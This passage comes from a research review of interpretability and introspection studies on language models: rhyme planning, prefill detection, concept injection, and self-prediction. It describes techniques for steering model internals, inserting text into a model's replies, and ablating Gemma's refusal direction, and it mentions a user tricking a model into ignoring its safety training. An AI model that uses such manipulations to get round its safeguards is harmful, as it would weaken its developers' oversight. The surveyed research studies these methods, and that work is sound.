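The researchers built a more interpretable approximation of the model and used it to trace how features affected one another. Features are internal patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. At the line break before the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". To check this in the model itself, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened one for "green". This changed the last word of the second line, but only when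 they intervened at the line break.

The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features made the model more likely to introduce a comparison with "like". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. For example, after a line about grey clouds and falling rain, the model wrote that all the world was "wet and green". The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some relevant features.

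They did not test a base model, but Maar, Paperno and colleagues did in *What's the Plan?* (2026). Their study covered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including both base and tuned versions of almost every model. They divide planning into forward planning, in which the network represents a later word in advance, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

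To change a planned rhyme, Maar and colleagues took a model's average activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, such as "pain", and subtracted the average for lines with another, such as "sick". They then added 1.5 times the difference at a single token near the end of a new line. Most of the models switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The method was much less effective in two base models that were already poor at rhyming.

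The test for backward planning removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Without the first line, the model has no indication that the second should rhyme. Every model still restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading up to it.

For instance, after a line ending in "brick", one model wrote that a house had stood for years, "enduring every trick". When steered towards a rhyme with "pain", it was more likely to write "enduring sun and rain".

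The same method worked on questions with one-word answers. The researchers steered a model at the question mark, away from an answer like "eye" and towards one like "heart". The model then used "an" less and "a" more, so the planned noun had affected the article before it.

In the tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, copying the activations of just two attention heads from a steered run into an unsteered one recovered between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. Throughout the second line, these heads read from the end of the first, so the network can retrieve the rhyme when it is needed instead of carrying it from word to word.

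Planning was stronger in larger models and in tuned ones, but the base models did it too. Predictive training is therefore enough to produce a state that represents a later word and helps cause it. This meets the causal part of the definition of an intention, but it may mean very little in a base model. The activations at the line break depend only on the text up to that point, so they are the same whether the next line was written by a human poet in a training document or is sampled from the model. The state is a forecast of someone else's words in the first case, and it helps cause the words only when the model's own output is sampled.

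The chat format marks whose turn it is, so a model tuned for chat could represent a line it is about to write differently from one it expects the user to write. The rhyme experiments did not compare these two cases.

### Settling on a topic

The evidence on topics shows a larger difference between base and tuned models. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave both versions of Llama-3.1-70B eight open prompts on subjects ranging from sports to philosophers, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each prompt from each version. The tuned model was more predictable on all eight prompts. It named fewer different topics and chose its most common topic more often.

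This alone doesn't show that the tuned model chose a topic before it began to write. It might choose pizza nine times out of ten only when it reaches the point of naming a food. The activations at the end of the prompt are identical in all 50 samples, so where the replies differ, those activations can't have determined the topic. At most they made one topic more likely than others.

To test for an earlier commitment, the researchers used prefills, which are words that someone else places at the start of a model's reply. They asked the model to describe haggis and kept the first few words of its answer, such as "Haggis is". They then placed these words at the start of a reply to either the same request or the open prompt about food, and measured output entropy as the model continued. If the model had already settled on another food for the open prompt, the prefill would conflict with that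 plan, though it would still fit the request to describe haggis.

In all eight cases, the tuned model's entropy was higher when the prefill followed the open prompt, while the base model's was lower. Asvin G. and Lindsey take the tuned model's result as a sign that the prefill conflicted with the topic the model had intended.

The link between surprise and entropy from the previous section suggests how such a conflict could work. That link depends on how far a word's surprise exceeds the entropy of the prediction. Suppose a base model gives 20 foods equal probability, while a tuned model gives pizza 90% and divides the rest equally among the other 19.

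| | Probability of haggis | Surprise of haggis (nats) | Entropy over foods (nats) | Excess surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Tuned model | 0.5% | 5.2 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

For the tuned model, the word is far more surprising than expected, so the entropy of its predictions should rise, while the base model's entropy should hardly change. In this account, the tuned model's "plan" is just a narrow prediction, and the conflict between the word and the plan is an ordinary prediction error.

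This doesn't explain why the base model's entropy was lower after the open prompt. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the prefill narrows a reply that could otherwise have gone in many directions. But the same prefill followed the specific request, so the narrowing can't be the whole explanation.

### Disowning an inserted word

Unlike these experiments, Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether a model uses its earlier state to judge its own words. A Claude model read a sentence, and the user asked what word came to mind. Lindsey filled in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", so that the model appeared to have said it. The user then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

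A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" is an unlikely response, or by looking up what it had been about to say before the word appeared. Lindsey distinguished these possibilities with concept injection, which steers a model with the activation pattern for a known concept. To get the pattern for bread, Lindsey took the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for a hundred other words.

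Lindsey added this pattern while the model was processing the original sentence, before the inserted reply. The text stayed the same, so the model should still have called "bread" an accident if it relied only on the words. If it also used its earlier internal state, it might detect the added pattern and accept the word.

Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the inserted word less often after such an injection. When it accepted the word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey compared this with injecting an unrelated concept, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. In another control, Lindsey injected bread only after the inserted word, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant to write that word. This had no similar effect, so representing bread while answering was not enough to produce the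 effect.

The injections worked best just past the middle of the network's layers, earlier than in Lindsey's tests of whether models notice injected concepts in general. The experiment used nine Claude models, all post-trained. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the strongest effect, though many of the others showed it to some degree.

This is good evidence that these models compare the words they appear to have said with a state from before those words. It is less clear what the injected state represents. It comes from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread, so it might work like a plan to say "bread". But it might also make the original sentence seem related to bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable answer to the question. Lindsey checked that the models could still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection had not overwritten its words, but it might have changed what the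 models associated with them.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with another speaker. If the user had said "bread" for no apparent reason, and the same injection made the model more likely to treat the word as something the user meant to say, then the model's judgment would depend on whether a word was expected, regardless of who said it. Lindsey leaves open how far models associate such states with the Assistant rather than with the user or anyone else in the conversation.

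In the mechanism that Lindsey considers most natural, certain attention heads would compare a word with the prediction the network made just before it, regardless of who produced the word. Tracking how unexpected each word was helps a network predict other people's text, so predictive training could favor such heads in a base model too. Post-training could then also use them to detect prefills.

### Swapping the question behind an answer

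Asvin G. and Lindsey studied a similar judgement in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to answer a question, examine its answer and end by saying whether researchers had written the beginning. The questions were the same pairs as before, such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis".

Their method depends on how attention works. For each token, an attention head computes a key and a value. At later tokens, the head uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens to take information from, and the values are that information. The network caches the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. The researchers replaced the cached entries for the user's question with those from the other question in the pair, without changing the text of the conversation.

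The researchers made the replacement in two situations. When the model had answered freely, they tried to make it treat the beginning of its answer as inserted by someone else. When they had inserted the beginning themselves, they tried to make the model accept it.

| | Free answer | Inserted beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the conversation | "Think of a food" | "Think of a food" |
| Beginning of the answer | A food the model chose | "Haggis is" |
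| Verdict before the replacement | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| Question whose keys and values they used | "Describe haggis" | "Describe haggis" |
| Verdict after the replacement | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The replacement caused the model to label a freely generated answer as not its own for all eight pairs, though for some pairs this depended on when the researchers made the replacement. For the inserted beginnings, they used the five pairs in which the model reliably detected short prefills. Before the replacement, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterward, this probability fell below 0.01 for four pairs and to 0.16 for the fifth, which concerned chemical elements.

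The replacement could work even when the researchers made it after the model had finished answering, just before it examined what it had written. The network had already processed the whole answer with the original question in its cache, so the activations for the answer could not reflect the new question. The model must therefore have made the comparison when it gave its verdict, not while it was writing.

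This fits the finding from the previous section that such verdicts don't depend on the patterns for surprise and entropy. The researchers showed this by splitting the effect of the replacement into the part that lay along those patterns and everything else. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the rest had the full effect.

Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the tokens of the user's question and later compares the answer with it. But those tokens also store the question, so after the replacement the network in effect has a request to describe haggis followed by an answer about pizza. It could detect that mismatch without using a stored intention. Likewise, "Haggis is" is an obvious way to begin an answer to "Describe haggis". The experiment therefore shows when the comparison happens and that it doesn't depend on surprise,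 but not that the answer is compared with a plan.

The model's verdicts before the replacement are more suggestive. Haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", yet the model correctly reported not having chosen it, so its verdict must have depended on something besides relevance. This might have been a stored topic, a fresh estimate of what it would have said, or the abrupt opening. The bread experiment helps here because it changed one concept and left the question unchanged, but it used different models and a different task.

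Both experiments also depend on asking the model questions, which makes them hard to repeat on a base model. Given a dialogue in which a character says "bread" and is then asked whether they meant it, a base model would answer as the character. Measuring entropy after an off-topic prefill doesn't require an answer, and on that measure the base model behaved in the opposite way from the tuned one.

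### What a prediction can reveal about authorship

A forecast can serve as a standard for judging authorship if the model remembers it. Suppose that someone else has written a word half the time, as the instructions to Llama said. Let q be the probability that the model would have written the word, and r the probability that the other writer would have chosen it. The chance that the word is the model's own is then

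q / (q + r)

If r is 0.02, a word that the model would have written 90% of the time has a 98% chance of being its own, while a word that it would have written 1% of the time has a 33% chance. The model should therefore classify the second word as probably not its own, even though it would occasionally have written it.

After saying "cannelloni", the customer at Rosa's knows that they said it and that they didn't mean it. A language model has no comparable record of having spoken, because a program outside the network samples each token and feeds it back in the same form as a token somebody typed. If the program samples a word that the model considered unlikely, the low probability is evidence that the model didn't intend the word, but also that the model didn't write it.

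Longer passages contain more evidence of who wrote them because the words' likelihood ratios multiply. If each word is on average 1.2 times as likely to come from the model as from the other writer, the odds after 25 words are about 95 to 1 that the model wrote the passage. A model that predicts its own text well could therefore identify most long insertions without any memory of having acted.

Actual models do much worse than this. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that contradicted a model's stable preference on a trivial matter, such as indie games over blockbusters, and later asked whether any of its earlier text came from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its own text. Its balanced accuracy, which weights inserted and genuine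 text equally, was 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Across models and conditions, accuracy in reporting insertions was barely correlated (0.08) with the rate of returning to the original preference. Opus 4.5 sometimes returned to its own preference without recognising the insertion, and sometimes followed the inserted view but correctly said afterwards that the text wasn't its own. When another model rephrased inserted reasoning, Claude models reported it much more often but showed no consistent change in how often they returned to their own preference. Models' answers were also affected by cues unrelated to authorship. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the attempt had succeeded, and Opus 4.5 sometimes based its verdict on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added.

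## Access to one's own states and dispositions

Claude Opus 4.5 missed most of the text that researchers had inserted into its replies, so it had little reliable information about where its own words came from. A causal self-model needs some information of this kind. To predict the crowd at Rosa's, the chatbot must first predict that it will recommend the restaurant. It could base that prediction on a log of its conversations or an article about what chatbots recommend. But if its developers then retrained it to recommend Luigi's instead, both would be out of date. The chatbot would still predict the change if it had access to whatever produces its recommendations. Without that access, it would have to rely on outside evidence, as it would when predicting anyone else's behavior.

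### What counts as introspection

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state. The first is accuracy, which models often fail by claiming knowledge they lack. The second is grounding, which means the description must depend causally on the state and would have been different if the state had been. If a model calls itself a transformer because it learned to do so in training, the description is accurate but not grounded.

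Internality requires this causal influence to run inside the network, not through text the model has already produced. A model does not meet this requirement if it infers from its own strange replies that a user has tricked it into ignoring its safety training, because any other reader could infer the same thing from those replies.

The last criterion is metacognitive representation. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because that is now the most likely word. To meet the criterion, it must first represent something like "a thought about love". This is the criterion closest to a causal self-model, since the stimulated state is a cause of the output and the model has to represent that cause. Lindsey doesn't demonstrate such representations directly,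 but looks for indirect evidence by asking whether the model notices anything unusual, which it can't answer just by saying "love".

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, define a process as introspective if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party could with the same amount of computation. When they had models reason about their own sampling temperature, they found that the models could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one. A model can infer that its temperature is high from its own erratic prose, but another model can infer the same thing by reading that prose.

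Šekrst adds the condition that the word "I" in a report must refer to the system that produces the report. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, a shopper can know that the shopper with the torn sack of sugar is making a mess without knowing "I am making a mess". Šekrst expects base models to fail this condition, because they complete sentences without any trained notion of a self.

### Noticing a planted concept

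Lindsey's main experiment uses concept injection, the method behind the "bread" experiment. Lindsey told a Claude model that researchers could plant "thoughts" in its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials, he added a concept's activation pattern to the model's activations, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported a planted thought and identified it correctly. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have worked out the answer from its own words.

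Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, identified an injected concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective strength and injected the concept about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. In one successful trial, Lindsey injected a pattern derived from text in capital letters, and the model said the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

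Most trials failed. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. After "amphitheaters", it began a denial, used the word by accident and only then noticed it, so the trial failed the internality criterion. Very strong injections overwhelmed the model or produced garbled text.

An injected concept may make the model more likely to talk about it, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey tested this with a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of trials. The explanation in the prompt matters more. When Lindsey left it out and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies seemed to reflect the injected concept.

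Lindsey also tested some base models. They often reported planted thoughts when there were none, and no model detected actual planted thoughts at a higher rate than it gave false alarms.

### What post-training changes

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the experiment on open models. The base version of Gemma3-27B reported a planted thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. The tuned version reported one in about 39% of trials with an injection and in none without. Post-training therefore eliminated false reports but hardly changed the rate of reports after an injection, whereas a general reluctance to say "yes" would have lowered both.

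The public checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B show when the change occurs. Macar and colleagues also trained some versions themselves on 5,000 preference pairs. Each score below is the rate of reported thoughts with an injection minus the rate without one.

| Training | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Released SFT model | −11.5 |
| Released DPO model | +9.8 |
| SFT model, then DPO | +14.4 |
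| SFT model, then another contrastive method | +14.3 |
| SFT model, then more SFT on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| SFT model, then DPO on shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| SFT model, then DPO on reversed pairs | −21.8 |
| Base model, then DPO without SFT | +8.4 |

The important part of the training is the contrast between a better and a worse reply, since training on the better replies alone didn't help. The subject of the replies mattered little, because pairs from any one domain produced some ability to detect injections, and no domain was necessary. Macar and colleagues did not find out why contrastive training has this effect. Injections can make replies incoherent, and the automatic judge counted incoherent replies as denials, so the negative scores don't necessarily mean that the models detected injections and denied them.

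By contrast, a related OLMo model already had low entropy on its own text after SFT, so the two abilities don't develop together.

The tuned Gemma model detected planted thoughts most reliably in the usual chat format. It detected them less reliably, but still without false alarms, when the prompt had no role labels or when the "user" had to do the detecting. But when the prompt was a story about an AI reporting its internal state, the model reported planted thoughts that weren't there. This is the failure Šekrst has in mind, because such reports describe a character and needn't depend on the network's own state.

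### From an injection to a "yes"

Macar and colleagues then traced how the tuned Gemma model detects an injection. They used transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate a layer's computation and break it into interpretable features.

By default, a set of "gate" features in the later layers pushes the answer towards "No". These features are most active when nothing has been injected. Injecting a concept at layer 37 of 62 activates many "evidence carriers" in the layers just after it. Each carrier responds more strongly as the injection grows in a particular direction. Some respond to specific concepts, such as geological terms for granite, while others respond to interjections and sudden turns in informal writing. Hundreds of thousands of carriers, each contributing a little, together suppress the gates. Once the gates are weak enough, the model can answer "Yes".

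Interventions support this account. When the researchers returned the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed gate activity into a run without an injection made the model report a planted thought up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the carriers' response to the injection roughly doubled the activity of the strongest gate.

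Naming the concept relies largely on other parts of the network. When the researchers supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and had the model continue, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time. After they restored the gates, it still did so 46.2% of the time. The gates therefore carry information that something has disturbed the network, but little about what it was. They are a plausible but very limited example of the metacognitive representation that Lindsey's last criterion requires.

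In the base model, the strongest gate responded much less to injections. Macar and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training develops the gating mechanism rather than just revealing an existing one.

### A bias toward "yes"

Injections might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much an injection increased the model's preference for "Yes" when they asked about a planted thought and when they asked questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999, so a "yes" from this model is not evidence of introspection.

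The objection doesn't apply to every model. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and injections did not make it say "yes" more often. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily, subtracted one pattern from the other, and injected the difference and its negative. If detection depended only on a single "yes" direction, Gemma should have detected at most one of the two injections, but it detected both for 23.3% of the pairs.

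A better test avoids yes-or-no questions. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model to identify the sentence. At the best layer and strength, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was right about 65% of the time and the 8-billion model about 88%, compared with 20% for guessing. With ten sentences, and averaged over many layers and strengths, they scored only 14.4% and 16.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. The models can locate an injected concept, but their accuracy depends heavily on how it is injected.

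Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made the task harder by allowing the answer "none". They injected a concept at one of ten positions, or nowhere, without changing the text, and scored only the first token of the answer. On concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, the tuned models Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B located the injection with average accuracies of 54%, 44% and 66%. Without an injection, they answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time.

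These models also had separate components for detecting and locating an injection. In each model, 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether it reported a position, while one or two later heads helped select which position. When Zou and colleagues copied the middle heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the later heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models usually reported the second position.

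### Noticing something without knowing what

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that passing these tests may reflect only a general ability to detect anomalies. The models they tested couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar limitation in large open models. The models could often tell that researchers had injected something without being able to say what it was, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether the models detected injections because the injections made ordinary text look improbable. This explained some of the detections but not all.

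Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is introspection if the anomaly is inside the network and the report meets Lindsey's criteria. In one control, they wrote the concept's name into the text without an injection, and the models rarely chose that position. In another, they used random activation patterns of the same size as the concept patterns, and accuracy was below chance. So the models were not just reacting to an odd word or to any large disturbance. These controls don't fully answer Singh and colleagues, because inserting one word is only one way to change the input.

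The disagreement is partly about the word "introspection", but the distinction matters for a causal self-model. A chatbot could detect an anomaly in its own states without knowing which restaurant it is inclined to name, which it needs to know to predict the crowd at Rosa's.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models can predict their own behavior. They asked a model to predict a property of its reply to a hypothetical prompt, such as the reply's second letter or whether a number in it would be even. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. They then gave the same model the prompt in a separate conversation and compared its reply with the prediction.

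Models were at first poor at predicting their own behaviour, so Binder and colleagues fine-tuned them on examples of it. They also trained a second model on the same examples to test whether it could predict the first model's behaviour just as well. On new kinds of prompts, Llama-3.1-70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, at 49.4% to 36.6%. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. This is evidence that models have privileged access to their own dispositions, since both models were trained on the same examples.

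Another experiment resembles retraining the chatbot to prefer Luigi's. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had partly shifted with the behaviour.

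Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A network asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might compute "Fuji" internally and then extract the "u". This would explain why an outsider does worse, since only the model can run the computation that produces its answer. But this requires little self-modeling, because the network answers a question about itself by partly doing the task and need not represent that the answer is its own.

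Self-simulation would also explain the failures. The models did no better than a simple guess at predicting the main character's name in a story they would write or the length of their reply, perhaps because such a reply is too long to simulate in one step. They also had no special insight into whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make them change their answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. These failures matter because a chatbot's influence often depends on long replies and on how it responds to users over several turns.

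*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) later tested models that lacked this special training, using tasks such as predicting a particular word of a future reply. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In another task, GPT-5.2 predicted what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. This prediction was closer to its eventual choice than its immediate answer to the dilemma was.

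However, the request for a forecast may simply have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully, without drawing on knowledge about itself. In Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that such a request spread the network's attention more widely over the dilemma, which they think leads to a broader analysis.

### Games that require self-prediction

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) uses games in which self-knowledge helps a model succeed, rather than asking for self-reports. In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a multiple-choice question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. It is told that this answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To follow the instruction reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

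A model may also change its answer just because the prompt is different, so an interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, compares the results with a version in which the earlier answer was merely "lost in transmission". It also considers three other strategies. A model that chose at random would do no better than chance on questions it had originally got wrong, one that picked implausible answers would rarely choose its original second choice, and one that added noise would have more spread-out probabilities.

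GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o fit none of these descriptions. When GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it chose its original second choice 57% of the time on one set of questions and 71% on the other, and its predictions became more concentrated. In Ackerman's later analysis, only these two models and GPT-4o Mini showed, on both sets, self-prediction that the alternative strategies couldn't explain. The effect was modest, and Ackerman thinks post-training plays a key role.

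Another explanation does not require self-knowledge. Someone who got a question wrong probably chose the most tempting wrong answer, so a model could avoid the option it would otherwise choose without representing that it had chosen this option before. Telling the model that someone else had given the wrong answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, so it does best if it can identify the questions it is likely to get wrong. Models did this with some success, but they also relied on how difficult a question looked. When such cues were controlled for, the correlations between the models' choices and measures of their knowledge were at most about 0.3 to 0.5.

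### Learning to report a disposition

Information can guide a network's behaviour even when the network can't report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, had preferences about the noise and price of washing machines. The training data contained only the choices, not descriptions of the preferences. The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how much weight the character gave to each feature.

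Early in training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to report its preferences accurately without being trained to do so. Smaller Qwen3 models trained in the same way learned to choose according to the intended preferences but did not learn to report them accurately.

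Where the information sits in the network seems to explain the change. In the later version, the learned preferences took effect five or six layers earlier. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller, 40-layer model, its reports became much more accurate. They suggest that preferences must be available early enough for the network's existing mechanisms to put them into words.

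They also compared which parts of the training adjustments mattered for choosing with which parts mattered for reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. This supports grounding, since choices and accurate reports seem to share a cause. However, the preferences belong to fictional characters, so the experiment shows that the network can access what it has learned, but not that it treats those dispositions as its own.

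### Reports that follow the prompt

Konrad (2026), in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, argues that even accurate self-reports are not enough to show that a model has a self-model. Suppose a report depends on a hidden state H, the prompt C and the examples D in that prompt. For any fixed intervention on the network, another mechanism could produce the same reports from C and D without using H. To tell these mechanisms apart, researchers must change the hidden state and the examples separately and see which the reports follow.

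Konrad asked tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how they would answer a question if researchers steered them toward an emotion such as joy. Some prompts included example answers that the model had given when steered toward a different emotion, such as anger. Konrad measured how much each prediction's wording overlapped with the model's answer under the wrong emotion, then subtracted its overlap with the answer under the right one. A positive score means the prediction was closer to the answer under the wrong emotion.

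| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Examples from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Actual answer under the right emotion | −0.957 | −0.751 | −0.900 |

The examples pulled all three models toward the wrong answer. Having the model correctly identify where the examples came from brought the scores close to zero. The effect was small, though. Even Llama's shift was only about 14% of the distance between its prediction without examples and the right answer. The models could barely predict their steered answers even without the examples.

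This test is also limited as evidence about introspection because the models made their predictions without steering, so the joyful state they were describing was absent from their networks. Relying on examples is reasonable when there is no such state to observe. Concept injection meets Konrad's demand more directly because it changes the hidden state without changing the prompt. But the usual experiments don't also vary misleading examples, so they don't show how easily the prompt could override a real signal.

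Other features of the prompt strongly affect detection in some models. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B could still detect injections without false alarms when the prompt was sceptical or penalised naming any concept. But requiring answers in a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma.

### Whether base models lack access or only the habit of reporting it

A base model's reports about itself are particularly weak evidence because it answers as whatever character the text suggests. A commenter on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* notes that the internet contains many examples of people introspecting, but argues that learning to predict their answers mostly trains a model in acting. This training would teach a model to observe itself only if its own processes were similar enough to people's that observing them helped it predict those answers.

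This explains why base models might report planted thoughts whether or not there are any, but it doesn't show that their networks contain no trace of the injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found such a trace in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a post-trained model, even when the model reported nothing. They injected a concept while the network processed the first part of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect the concept only through the keys and values stored from the earlier text.

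With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to its earlier layers. Late in the network, the signal for "yes" was much stronger after an injection, but it weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. The model's answer therefore didn't reflect information that was present a few layers earlier.

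The researchers could also bring the information out with a prompt. When they added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. Responses to questions with obvious answers hardly changed, so this wasn't a general bias toward "yes". With some prompts, the network could also identify which of nine concepts they had injected. It recognised programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but never recognised cats or bread.

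The effect of the prompt varied between models. The same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A model could also identify a concept just because the injected pattern persisted, without recognising the pattern as an intervention. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that they haven't established metacognitive representation.

Post-training may hide some of the access that tuned models have to their own states. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests. Its detection rate for fairly weakly injected concepts then rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. In another experiment, they trained a single constant adjustment to the network's activations, which raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms.

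What a base model has before any of this training is less clear. The weak gates in Gemma's base version suggest that it lacks part of the detection mechanism, as well as the tendency to report. But OLMo's base model gained some ability to detect injections from brief training on preference pairs, and the subject of the pairs hardly mattered. This suggests that the base network already had some of the necessary components, such as features that respond to disturbances, and that contrastive training connected them to the answer.

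Hahami and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to locate injections, and its average accuracy rose from 9.6%, about the level of guessing, to 60.6%. They say the training unlocked a latent ability, but rapid improvement doesn't prove the ability was already there, and the training may have created it. On a related task without direct training, which was to choose the sentence with the stronger injection, the best average accuracy was 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

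Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest using their method to compare base and tuned versions of a model. This could reveal a signal in the middle layers even if the base model's answers don't depend on that signal. Questions about an injection's location would also suit a base model, because it could complete a sentence such as "The sentence with the injected thought is number" without playing a character who would admit to having an injected thought.

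## Learning to act from records of others acting

Even a chatbot that could predict its own recommendation would need to know what effect recommendations have to predict the crowd at Rosa's. A base model can learn this only from text that records other people's actions. People have long disagreed about whether cause and effect can be learned from such text at all.

The sceptical argument comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranks causal questions on three levels: what goes with what, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Data from a lower level generally can't settle questions on a higher one. Suppose restaurants that play music are usually full. Music may attract diners, or owners may turn it on when the room fills, and either would produce the same records. Pearl concluded that a system that only fits observed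 data is limited to the lowest level, whatever its training objective.

Text records interventions as well as observations. If a café owner tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to play music, and writes down the choice and how many people come, anyone who reads the notes can work out how the music affects attendance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. In the same way, a network can passively receive data that describe interventions.

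### An agent that copies an experimenter

Lampinen and colleagues start with a formal argument about systems of variables X₁ … Xₙ, in which some variables influence others without forming loops. An expert demonstrates on many such systems. Each time, the expert sets every variable in turn, sees what changes, and then uses the results to reach a goal:

do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), followed by the best actions for the goal

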